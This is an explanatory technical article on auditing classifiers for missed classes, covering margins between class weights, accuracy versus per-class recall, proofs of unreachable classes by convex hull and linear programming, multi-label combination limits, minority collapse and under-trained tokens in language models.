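# Finding the classes a trained classifier misses by comparing its feature weights with expert expectations

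## What it means for a classifier to miss a class

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter has two classes, a diagnostic tool may have dozens, and a language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, has tens of thousands. A training procedure fits the sorting rule to correctly labeled examples, so programmers do not write it by hand. People usually test the trained classifier by counting how many new examples it gets right.

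That count can be high even when the classifier never predicts one of the classes. A missing prediction is a class that the classifier should predict for some inputs but never does, or does far too rarely. Many classifiers store numbers for how strongly each feature of the input counts for or against each class. One way to search for missing predictions is to have someone who knows the field compare those numbers with what they would expect. A doctor, for example, would expect recent travel to the tropics to count towards malaria. However, because of the classifier's arithmetic, it may never predict a class even though that class's own numbers all look sensible.

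### How a classifier arrives at an answer

The classifier receives each input as a list of features x, such as the brightness of each pixel or a 1 or 0 for whether a patient has a cough. For each class k, it has a list of feature weights w_k, one per feature, and a bias term b_k that does not depend on the input. It multiplies each feature by its weight, sums the products and adds the bias term. The result, w_k·x + b_k, is the class's raw score, or logit.

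Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative, so most classifiers convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. In the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, an image gets logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, and the argmax rule predicts the class with the highest score, so a program that needs only the prediction can skip the probabilities.

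Some tasks allow several labels at once. For example, one hospital stay can involve both diabetes and a fracture. The classifier then applies a sigmoid function to each logit separately to get a probability, and assigns every label whose probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. It misses a correct label when that label's probability is below the threshold, regardless of the other labels' probabilities.

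Deep neural networks usually also compute their final scores from weighted features. In *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) write the last layer of an image classifier as weights and biases applied to features computed by earlier layers. These computed features don't have names a doctor would recognise, so auditors often use feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature of the original input changed a score.

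### Only differences between classes count

Under the argmax rule the size of a logit means nothing until one sets it beside the other logits. The margin of class k over a rival class j on the input x is

(w_k − w_j)·x + (b_k − b_j).

Class k is the prediction when its margin over every rival is positive. With ten classes that makes nine conditions, and failing one of them is enough to lose the input. (Dive into Deep Learning keeps the word "margin" for the true class's lead over its strongest rival, which is the smallest of these numbers.)

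A feature therefore helps class k against class j only if its weight for k is larger than its weight for j. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Softmax regression* explain that a feature with a large weight for one class does not necessarily favour that class, because its weight for another class may be larger.

Another reason to distrust a single class's weights is that different weights can give the same probabilities. Adding the same list of numbers a, one per feature, to the weights of every class changes each logit by the same amount, a·x. The factor exp(a·x) then appears in both the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula and cancels, so no probability changes on any input. The same holds for adding a constant to every bias term. Infinitely many weight tables therefore describe the same classifier, and a given weight is positive in some of them and negative in others.

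Which table of weights a user sees depends on the software. Penalizing large weights during training picks out one version, as the Edinburgh notes explain for the two-class case. Another convention fixes one class's weights at zero and fits the rest. The differences w_k − w_j are the same in every version, so an expert's expectations can meaningfully be compared only with these differences. Classifiers with a separate sigmoid per label are an exception, because each logit is compared with a fixed threshold, so shifting the weights changes the output.

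### Why accuracy can hide a missing class

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Google's developer material gives an example with 100 tumours, 9 of them malignant. One model finds 1 of the 9 malignant tumours and mislabels 1 benign tumour, so its accuracy is 91%. A model that labels every tumour benign has the same accuracy.

The failure shows up in the recall of a class, which is the share of its true cases that the model labels as that class. Here, recall for malignant tumours is 1 in 9, or about 11%. It follows from the definitions in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024) that accuracy is the average of the recalls of all classes, with each class weighted by its share of the cases. A class that makes up 1% of the data can therefore lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the model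 never predicts it.

Giving each class equal weight helps somewhat. Opitz calls the plain average of the class recalls macro recall, and shows that it does not change when the class frequencies change. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) reports a two-class simulation in which accuracy became more distorted as either class grew more common, while balanced accuracy, another name for macro recall, stayed robust. But with fifty classes, one that the classifier never predicts lowers macro recall by at most two percentage points, which a reader would hardly notice, so the recall of each class has to be checked separately.

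Evaluation software can make a missed class harder to notice. In one anecdotal example from May 2020, a user posted the log of a two-class neural network on a support forum, under the title *1 class was never predicted by the model and were excluded*. The network had assigned all 4,655 test cases to the more common class, so it missed all 448 cases of the other. The log listed an accuracy of 0.9038. It also listed a recall of 1.0 and an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.9494, because the program computed these two for the common class only. The program did warn that it had left one class out of the average precision.

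Recall can't be measured for a class with no cases in the test set, and an estimate from two or three cases is almost worthless. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), a study of systems that assign standard diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, notes that uniform sampling fills a test set with common codes and hides how systems perform on rare ones. The study instead grouped summaries by how many training examples their rarest code had, and drew 50 summaries from each of three groups: up to 100 examples, 101 to 1,000, and more than 1,000.

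A second useful measure is the number of times the model predicts a class divided by the number of times the class occurs. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, call this the underestimation score. A score of 0 means the model never predicts the class, and a score of 0.5 means the model predicts it half as often as the class occurs. The score needs only these two totals, so it works even when nobody knows the true label of each case, as long as a reliable count of the class exists from another source.

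The ratio can fail to reveal a missed class, though, because it equals recall divided by precision, where precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct. If a model labels ten flu patients as malaria and ten malaria patients as flu, the ratio for malaria can be 1 while its recall is zero. So although a low ratio is good evidence of a missing prediction, a ratio near 1 does little to rule one out.

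Rare classes are especially likely to show a low ratio, and the analysis by Li and colleagues suggests why. Once training has settled, and if all classes carry equal weight in training, the probabilities that the model gives to a class add up, over the training data, to roughly the number of cases of that class. In this sense, the model does not underestimate the rare class, but it can still miss most of its cases. Suppose a common class has ten times as many cases as a rare one, and the model gives common cases an average probability of 0.92 for their true class. The remaining 0.08 goes to the rare class, which adds up to 0.8 over ten common cases. For the rare class's total to match its number of cases, the rare cases can then average only 0.2 for their own class, so at least three fifths of them must fall below a threshold of 0.5 and be missed.

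If the model separates the classes better, so that common cases average a probability of 0.98, rare cases average 0.8 and the problem largely disappears. The shortfall arises at the last step, when the threshold turns probabilities into labels.

### Four different omissions

Low recall has several possible causes, and they call for different checks.

In the simplest case, the class is not in the classifier's output list, so the classifier cannot return it. A textbook from the software company Wolfram describes a model that tells cars from trucks by their weight. Its two probabilities sum to 1, so it answers "car" or "truck" even for something that is neither, unless its designers add a probability threshold below which it gives no answer. Label lists taken from past data are prone to such gaps. According to *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), the notes in MIMIC-III, a widely used database of hospital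 records, cover only around 9,000 diagnosis codes, just over half the number used in practice. A model that takes its list from those notes cannot produce the remaining codes. A test set from the same notes does not contain them either, so test scores will not reveal the gap. The weights will not reveal it either, because the model has none for the missing codes. Finding the gap requires comparing the model's list with the list that the field uses.

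A label can also be on the list and still be an unreachable class, meaning that no feature vector gives it the highest score. This happens when its margin conditions contradict one another. For instance, if the weights and bias term of a class lie exactly halfway between those of two rivals, its logit always lies halfway between theirs and can never exceed both. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) turns the question into a set of inequalities that a computer can solve, so this kind of miss can be proved from the weights and bias terms, without test data.

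When several labels can apply at once, the same problem affects combinations of labels. Each label whose weights are not all zero has some feature vector that switches it on, but *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) points out that a model with far fewer features than labels can output only a small fraction of all label combinations. Such a medical coding system might be able to output each of two diagnoses separately but not both together.

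Other classes can be produced by some feature vector but not by any realistic input. Grivas and colleagues attribute this to the bias terms. Without bias terms, multiplying all features by the same positive number never changes which class scores highest. With them, it can, so a class may score highest only at feature values that no real input produces. In their own search, they assumed that every feature stays between −100 and 100. To a user, a class that no realistic input produces looks the same as an unreachable one, since the label never appears. An auditor needs to know what values the features can take, because proving that some vector produces the class does not show that a real input can.

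The last omission is the hardest to notice, because the model predicts the class, perhaps well, but misses it for an identifiable group. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs whose training images show only black dogs and only white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in those images, so the model may learn only colour. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Colour is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Lakkaraju and colleagues built their search method on the assumption that such errors cluster in particular regions of the feature space, and an expert who asks "which dogs?" relies on much the same assumption.

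Cunningham and Delany measured a case of this on a standard dataset of 48,842 people, where the task is to predict who earns more than 50,000 a year. They trained one model of 5 decision trees and one of 50, with accuracies of 85% and 86%. Of the women in the data, 11% were high earners, but the smaller model predicted 6%, about 0.55 times the true share. Both models predicted too few high earners overall, and the shortfall was worse for women. On a second dataset, about reoffending, the simpler model was more accurate but also underestimated reoffending among white defendants more, so choosing the more accurate model would have made the omission larger.

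### A worked example

The following classifier is invented. It has three classes and three yes/no features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Class | Fever | Cough | Travel | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cold | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Malaria | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The malaria row will probably look right to a doctor, because fever counts for malaria, travel counts for it even more, and cough counts slightly against it. The low bias term seems reasonable for a disease that few patients have. We can also work out every answer the model can give, because three yes/no features have only eight combinations. The last column relates to a repair introduced later.

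| Patient has | Flu | Cold | Malaria | Prediction | Malaria's margin over flu | Prediction with malaria's bias term at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 | cold | −3.0 | cold |
| fever | 3.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | flu | −3.5 | flu |
| cough | 2.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | cold | −5.0 | cold |
| travel | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | cold | −1.0 | malaria |
| fever, cough | 4.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | flu | −5.5 | flu |
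| fever, travel | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | flu | −1.5 | malaria |
| cough, travel | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | cold | −3.0 | cold |
| all of them | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | flu | −3.5 | flu |

The model never predicts malaria, because malaria's margin over flu is always negative. The margin starts at −3.0 and changes by −0.5 for fever, −2.0 for cough and +2.0 for travel. Its highest value, for a traveller with no symptoms, is −1.0. The doctor saw that fever has a positive weight for malaria, but fever lowers the margin because its weight for flu is larger. If 10 patients in 1,000 had malaria, the model could miss all of them and still reach 99% accuracy.

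The doctor would have seen the problem if flu's row had been subtracted from all three rows of the table. This changes no probability, but it makes malaria's weights −0.5, −2.0 and 2.0 and its bias term −3.0. If cold's row is subtracted instead, malaria's fever weight is +2.5, because fever does favour malaria over a cold. The statement "fever should count for malaria" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which class malaria is being compared with.

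Strictly speaking, malaria is not an unreachable class. A feature vector with no symptoms and a travel value of 2 would score 2.0 for malaria, 1.5 for cold and 1.0 for flu. But travel cannot take the value 2, so no patient is in the region where malaria scores highest. An auditor who only checked whether some vector produces malaria would have passed this model.

The obvious repair is to raise malaria's bias term from −2.0 to 0. Malaria now appears for the traveller with a fever, as it should, but also for the traveller with no symptoms at all. No other value of the bias term does better. To win the feverish traveller from flu it must be above −0.5, and to leave the healthy traveller with the label cold it must be below −0.5. The fault is in the fever weight. Leave the bias term at −2.0 and raise malaria's fever weight from 1.5 to 3.5, and the feverish traveller without a cough is the only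 one of the eight whom the model labels as malaria. (A traveller with both fever and cough still gets flu, which a doctor might want to discuss.)

One could also change the decision rule without changing the weights. In the original model, softmax gives the feverish traveller a 17% probability of malaria, compared with 12% for the healthy traveller and under 3% for everyone else. A rule that flags malaria at 15% or above would pick out the right patient.

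### The audit in outline

In an audit based on this arithmetic, people who know the field first write down which classes the model should have and, for each easily confused pair, which features should favour one class over the other and roughly how strongly. They do this before seeing any weights because a plausible row of numbers, like the malaria row, is easy to approve after the fact. The auditor then examines the model's output list, followed by the bias terms and the differences between the classes' weights.

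The auditor next compares the model's weights with the doctor's expectations. Suppose the doctor had written that fever together with travel should favour malaria over flu. The model's difference for fever is −0.5 and its difference for travel is +2.0, and with the bias terms the margin comes to −1.5, so the expectation fails. The auditor now suspects that the model misses malaria and checks this on real patients with malaria if the records contain any, or on made-up patients with a fever and a recent journey if they do not. This check is necessary because a mismatch in a single weight does not prove that the model misses the class. In the model with the raised bias term, the difference for fever is still −0.5, but that model labels the feverish traveller correctly.

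## Proofs that a class cannot be predicted

An auditor needs only the classifier's weights and bias terms, not a doctor's input, to prove that a class is unreachable. The argument is easiest to follow when the classifier has no bias terms.

### A class surrounded by its rivals

Take a classifier with two features and four classes. Three classes have the weight vectors (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the fourth has (0.2, 0.1). On a sheet of graph paper the first three are the corners of a triangle, and the fourth lies inside it. The triangle is the convex hull of its corners, which means the set of all their weighted averages. With shares of 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275, the average comes out at the fourth class:

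0.4·(2, 0) + 0.325·(−1, 2) + 0.275·(−1, −2) = (0.2, 0.1)

Without bias terms, the fourth class's logit is therefore the same weighted average of the other three logits, on every input. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the fourth class's logit can never be higher than all three of the others. Even the feature vector (2, 1), which points in the same direction as the fourth class's weights, gives logits of 4, 0, −4 and 0.5.

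Conversely, if a class's weight vector lies outside the hull of the others, some straight line (in more dimensions, a flat surface) separates it from them. The classifier then predicts that class for a feature vector at right angles to the line and pointing towards the class's side.

Lowering the decision threshold helps little here, although it would have made malaria predictable in the earlier example. The fourth class's probability never exceeds about 25.2%, and it peaks near the zero vector, where the model barely distinguishes the four classes.

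Thomas Cover studied this geometry in 1967, as Grivas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Stolen Probability* (2020), Demeter, Kimmel and Downey applied it to language models, whose classes are words. They proved that a word inside the hull always has a lower probability than some word on the hull. In their example, the phrase "the United States of America", the last word is rarer than the ones before it. Rare words often have short weight vectors, which may end up inside the hull. If that happened to "America", the model could never give it a high probability, however obvious the context made it.

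Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small language models they had trained on the Wikitext-2 corpus. In one type of model they counted 6,155 interior words with 50 features, 5,205 with 100 and 2,064 with 200. These counts are rough because computing the exact hull took too long above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate detector. They could validate it only in ten dimensions or fewer, where almost all the words it flagged were interior, but it found only 68% of the interior words. They also tuned the detector for each model to flag at least 1,000 words.

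The probabilities the model gave the flagged words are better evidence. In the 200-feature model, the 500 flagged words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.113%, compared with 99.0% for the top 500 of the remaining words. A simple model based on counts of three-word sequences reached 12.5% for the flagged words, so the text did contain places where they were likely.

The problem barely showed in the overall score. They mixed the three-word counts into another of their models wherever a flagged word was likely to follow. Test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 645.6 to 306.7 on the flagged words but only from 67.4 to 67.0 overall.

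### The exact test with bias terms

A bias term can make an interior word predictable, although Demeter and colleagues thought it could not, since it only multiplies the word's score by a constant factor before normalisation. If the fourth class above has a bias term of 1 and the others have 0, it scores highest whenever both features are zero.

In a classifier with bias terms, a class is unreachable exactly when some weighted average of its rivals has the same feature weights as the class and a bias term at least as high. A low bias term alone therefore cannot make a class unreachable. If the class's feature weights lie outside the convex hull of its rivals' weights, some feature vector will produce the class, although the vector's values may have to be unrealistically large.

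The exact test that Grivas and colleagues devised starts from the margins. To win on the input x, class t needs a positive margin, (w_t − w_j)·x + (b_t − b_j), over every rival j. Each of these inequalities divides the feature space in two and keeps one side, and the class is unreachable if the sides that remain have no point in common. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, can decide this. The programme looks for the largest ball that fits into the region where the class wins:

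maximise r, subject to (w_t − w_j)·x + (b_t − b_j) ≥ r‖w_t − w_j‖ for every rival j, and −100 ≤ x_i ≤ 100 for every feature i.

Here ‖w_t − w_j‖ is the length of the difference vector. Dividing the margin by this length gives the distance from x to the boundary with rival j, so the constraints keep x at least r away from every boundary. The x with the largest r is called the Chebyshev centre. If the programme finds an x with a positive r, that x proves the class is reachable. If there is no solution, the class is unreachable within the limits on the features.

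The radius r is how far the features can shift in any direction before the classifier predicts another class. In the example, a bias term of 1 gives the fourth class a triangular region with a radius of about 0.47. At a bias term of 0.1 the radius is 0.047, and at 0 the region disappears. A class with a tiny radius passes the test, but the earlier layers would have to produce almost exactly the right features for the classifier to predict it.

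The limits of ±100 keep the ball from growing without bound, but they can also change the result, because a class that scores highest only when a feature reaches 150 will be reported as unreachable. To check whether real features stay within the limits, Grivas and colleagues ran ten million sentence pairs through two of the translation models in which they had found unreachable classes. The features ranged from −57.47 to 58.87 in one model and from −95.4 to 94.4 in the other, so both stayed within the limits, though the second came close to exceeding them.

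### A quick search first

The exact test is slow for more than about 1,000 classes. A translation model may have 30,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and each would need its own linear programme with nearly 30,000 inequalities. Grivas and colleagues therefore run a faster search first, which shows that most tokens can be predicted.

The search starts with the class's own weight vector as the input. If the class wins, it is reachable and the search is over. If rival i wins instead, the search reflects x across the boundary between the two classes, as in a mirror:

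x_new = x − 2m(w_t − w_i) / ‖w_t − w_i‖²

where m is the margin of class t over rival i. The reflection reverses the sign of the margin, so class t now beats rival i by as much as it lost before. Another rival may have moved ahead in the meantime, in which case the search reflects again.

In the four-class example with a bias term of 0.1 for the fourth class, two reflections are enough:

| Step | Feature vector | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
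|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| Reflect against class 1 | (−0.08, 0.12) | −0.15 | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Reflect against class 2 | (0.02, −0.04) | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Without the bias term, the search would continue without success. It stops after 2,500 steps, but reaching this limit does not prove that the class cannot be predicted, so the exact test is then used to determine whether it can be.

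### Unreachable tokens in real models

Grivas and colleagues tested 7 language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and 143 translation models. None of the language models had an unreachable token, which the quick search showed in fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Thirteen of the translation models had unreachable tokens, all of them among the 32 models from the Helsinki NLP group. The 111 translation models from three other sources had none.

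Most of the affected tokens were single characters, and many of the others were garbled strings. The only two word stems were "erecti", which came mostly from misspellings and rare word forms in clinical text, and the capitalized stem of the Russian word for "preliminary". The models can still write these words by combining other fragments, so the authors expected no visible effect on translation quality. A diagnostic classifier cannot compensate in this way, because it cannot build a missing label such as "malaria" from other labels.

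The proof also assumes that the model always outputs the highest-scoring token. Translation systems usually keep several candidate translations and compare them at the end, so a token that never scores highest may still appear in the output. Grivas and colleagues left open whether this happens.

Other work suggests that unreachable tokens are rare. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same code on two more language models and finding none. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved that an output layer with far fewer features than tokens can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, even if its weights are random. This result concerns what such layers can express, so it does not show that any particular trained model is free of unreachable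 tokens. Basri and Jacobs also derived an upper limit on how many probabilities a trained layer can specify.

The number of features is a poor guide to whether a model has unreachable classes. Two features are enough to make any number of classes reachable if the weight vectors are different points on a circle, since each is then a corner of the hull (Godey and Artzi, 2026, *Lost in Backpropagation*). With random weights for 10,000 classes, Grivas and colleagues expected no unreachable classes above about 30 features. Yet some of the Helsinki models, which have 512 features, have unreachable tokens, while the smallest models in the study, with 256 features, had none.

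An auditor also cannot test one copy of a model and trust the rest. Three Chinese–English models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training had 8, 3 and 366 tokens that needed the exact test. All of these tokens were reachable, but the weights of the three models were clearly arranged very differently.

### Models that give several labels at once

When each label has its own sigmoid and a threshold of 0.5, a label is on if its logit is positive. Suppose three labels have the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and no bias terms. The third logit is always minus the sum of the other two, so the three logits can never be all positive or all negative, and the model can output only 6 of the 8 on/off combinations. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the third label makes "all on" possible but not "all off", so the model can then output 7.

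Other weights would rule out a different pair of combinations, but still a pair. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* takes the general count from a theorem that Cover proved in 1965. With n labels, d features and no bias terms, the number of reachable combinations is

2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula holds as long as no d of the weight vectors are linearly dependent, which for two features means that no two lie on the same line through the origin. Training can influence which combinations are reachable but not how many. With 20 labels and 5 features, the model can output 10,072 of the 1,048,576 combinations, or just under 1%.

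That may be harmless, since most combinations of diagnoses never occur in a patient. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* therefore tested the combinations that did occur in three test sets: hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III with 8,921 diagnosis and procedure codes, biomedical abstracts with 20,000 subject headings, and photographs with 8,933 object labels. The researchers trained each model with output layers of different widths and used a linear programme to check whether each combination was reachable. The table gives the median number of reachable combinations over three training runs.

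| Features | Discharge summaries (of 3,371) | Abstracts (of 10,000) | Photographs (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 229 | 880 | 2,758 |
| 50 | 1,515 | 6,498 | 8,439 |
| 100 | 3,137 | 9,951 | 9,997 |
| 200 | 3,370 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With 50 features, the model could not have coded more than half of the discharge summaries correctly, whatever their text contained. An unreachable combination of codes guarantees at least one wrong code in a summary, but the model may still get the others right. With 500 features, every combination in the clinical test set was reachable. Future patients may have combinations that were not in the test set, and there are far too many possible combinations to check individually.

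### An output layer with a guarantee

*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* introduces an output layer, based on the discrete Fourier transform, that can produce every combination of up to k labels, so there is no need to check whether those combinations can be predicted. The limit is practical because real records have few labels each. No summary in the MIMIC-III data has more than 80 codes.

Picture the labels spaced evenly around a circle. The layer has 2k + 1 features with fixed weights, which training does not change. Apart from constant factors, the logit of the label at angle t is

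x_0 + x_1 cos t + x_2 sin t + … + x_{2k−1} cos kt + x_{2k} sin kt.

The features thus set the shape of a wave around the circle, and a label is on if the wave is above zero at its position. Such a wave can cross zero at any chosen 2k points. Switching on one label takes two crossings, one on each side, so 2k crossings are enough for any k labels. For 80 codes, the layer needs 161 fixed features.

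However, the regions can become extremely small. With k = 1 and 8,921 labels, a wave of height 1 that peaks at one label is less than a millionth lower at the next, so the features must be almost perfect to switch on one label without its neighbours. The researchers therefore added ordinary trainable features, which cannot break the guarantee because setting them all to zero leaves the original wave.

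With 25 trainable features added to the fixed ones, the Fourier layer could predict all 3,371 clinical combinations, compared with 229 for the ordinary layer. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Fourier layer had 186 features in total. On the abstracts, a Fourier layer with 100 trainable features scored better than an ordinary layer with 200, so the guarantee did not reduce accuracy there.

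In the check on the abstracts, the linear programme also failed to confirm a handful of combinations that the theorem guarantees are possible with 25 trainable features. The solver classified one of them as impossible and had numerical problems with the rest, probably because the regions were too small for its precision. A class that a solver classifies as unreachable may therefore still have a region too small for the solver to find.

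### Classes that are reachable only on paper

A proof that a network can predict a class does not guarantee that it will learn to. Godey and Artzi tested this with an artificial language in which every text is a single symbol repeated. A network with two or more features can in principle predict these texts almost perfectly, however many symbols there are. They trained networks with 576 features on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies no learning rate they tried worked properly.

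The proposed explanation is that the output layer loses information during training. Each training step produces one correction per symbol, but these corrections have to pass through the 576 features to reach the rest of the network, and most of the information is lost. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because the amount of training text stayed the same as the vocabulary grew. Each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times in the largest. The reported losses are also averages over all symbols, so they don't show whether the network missed particular symbols every time.

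Even a well-trained network may never receive an input that produces the class. In the earlier example, the quick search would count malaria as predictable on its first attempt, using a fever value of 1.5, a cough value of −0.5 and a travel value of 2, which no patient can have. An auditor who knows the possible values can use them as the bounds in the linear programme instead of ±100. With all three features kept between 0 and 1, the programme would prove that no patient gets the malaria label.

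This works because the features in that example are facts about a patient. In a deep network, earlier layers compute the features, and the auditor usually knows only the range of values each feature took on a sample of inputs. No input produces many of the feature vectors within those ranges, and a class that wins only on such vectors will still pass the test.

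## Measurements of the output weights of rare classes

A class can pass the exact test for reachability and still have weights that training barely shaped. If a model learned one class from thousands of examples and another from five, the difference usually affects the weights in its last layer, and an auditor can measure this effect without any test cases.

### Low bias terms and short weight vectors

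A classifier trained on features that carry no information can do no better than give each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. It does this by setting the bias terms to the logarithms of those shares. The bias term for a class with 1% of the data is then about 3.9 lower than for a class with 50%, because ln 50 is about 3.9. Informative features change these values, but class size still matters. The bias terms also explain why Li and colleagues found that a class's total predicted probability matches its number of cases. Training settles only when a small change in a bias term no longer reduces the loss, which happens when the two are equal.

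A bias term also depends on how people measure the features. If a hospital records degrees above 37 instead of the full temperature, each class's bias term must rise by 37 times its temperature weight to keep the predictions the same. Subtracting each feature's average from its values makes bias terms easier to compare.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, studied image datasets with very unequal classes, including one with 1,000 classes of 5 to 1,280 images each. After ordinary training, classes with more images tended to have weight vectors with larger norms, or lengths. When the researchers retrained only the last layer and sampled every class equally often, the norms became more similar. They left the bias terms out of one of their corrections for the imbalance because these terms hardly affected the predictions,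 so an auditor who checked only the bias terms of such a network might find no sign of the imbalance.

A class with a short weight vector is at a disadvantage because its logit is proportional to the vector's norm. Suppose a common class has the weight vector (2, 0) and a rare class has (0.5, 0.87), which is half as long and points 60 degrees away. For the feature vector (0.5, 0.87), which points exactly in the rare class's direction, both logits are still about 1.0. If both weight vectors had length 1, the logit would be 1.0 for the rare class and 0.5 for the common class.

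Norms can mislead, though, because they differ between weight tables that describe the same classifier. In the malaria classifier described earlier, malaria has the longest vector (2.55, compared with 2.50 for flu and 2.24 for cold), yet the model never predicts it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours the version in which the classes' vectors average to zero. An auditor can put any softmax classifier into this form by subtracting the average vector from each class's vector. In this example, doing so makes flu's vector the shortest, although the model predicts flu for half of the possible patients.

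Some training methods reverse the pattern. *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem* (2023) analyses a two-stage method whose second stage combines weight decay with a loss that counts rare classes more heavily. With this method, rare classes end up with longer vectors than common ones. A norm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developers trained the model.

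### Minority collapse

The weight vectors of rare classes can also become identical. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this from a simplified network in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They kept only the last layer, without bias terms, and let the features of each training example take any values. They limited the average squared length of the weight vectors and of the feature vectors, much as weight decay does in a real network, and asked which weights and features minimise the training loss.

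With equal class sizes, the solution spreads the classes' vectors as far apart as possible. For unequal sizes, Fang and colleagues gave each common class n_A examples and each rare class n_B, with an imbalance ratio R = n_A/n_B. As R grows, the angles between the rare classes' vectors shrink. Above a threshold R_0, all the rare classes have the same vector, an effect the researchers call minority collapse. The common classes dominate the loss, so separating them reduces it more than separating the rare ones.

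The finite threshold comes from solving the simplified model numerically. Fang and colleagues proved only that the differences between the rare classes' vectors shrink to zero as R goes to infinity. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) reports that other researchers later derived an exact threshold for squared-error loss, and it seeks one for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

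If classes k and j have the same weight vector, the margin (w_k − w_j)·x is zero on every input. The model therefore gives both classes the same probability whatever the features are, and cannot distinguish them. Adding bias terms would not solve the problem, because among classes with identical weights, the one with the highest bias would score highest on every input and the model would never predict the others.

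To test whether real networks collapse, Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles), two sets of small images with ten classes each. They kept all the images of each common class, 6,000 in FashionMNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR10, and removed most images of 3, 5 or 7 rare classes. In both designs, the rare classes' vectors pointed the same way once R was large enough. The simplified model closely predicted the value of R at which this happened for VGG on CIFAR10, and stronger weight decay lowered that value.

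Complete collapse can require an extreme imbalance. With seven common classes, ResNet reached it at R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which left two images per rare class, and at R = 5,000 on CIFAR10, which left one.

The networks predicted rare classes poorly at lower ratios. At R = 1,000 on FashionMNIST, with 6 images per rare class, the same kind of ResNet labeled only 5.5% of the rare classes' test images correctly, while its overall accuracy was 66%. Across both designs and all three splits, accuracy on the rare classes ranged from 5.5% to 34%. Networks trained on 6 images of every class did better on the rare classes, so the added images of the common classes, and not only the shortage of rare ones, made the rare classes harder to recognize.

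### Under-trained tokens in language models

Language models, whose classes are the tokens in their vocabulary, allow a larger test of whether weights reveal neglected classes. Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens rarely or never occur in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used the weights to find such tokens and then checked them by prompting the models.

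One of Land and Bartolo's indicators uses the output weights. Each training step lowers the scores of incorrect tokens. Tokens that are never correct receive similar updates, so their vectors come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and measured the angle between this average and every other token's vector.

Their other indicator is the norm of a token's input vector, which represents the token in the model's input. If a token never appears in training, this vector either shrinks towards zero through weight decay or stays at its small starting value. The indicator works only in models that store input and output vectors separately, but it does not require a list of unused tokens.

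Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious, leaving out those unsuitable for automatic prompts. They used repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
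| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 999 | 49 | 5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% |

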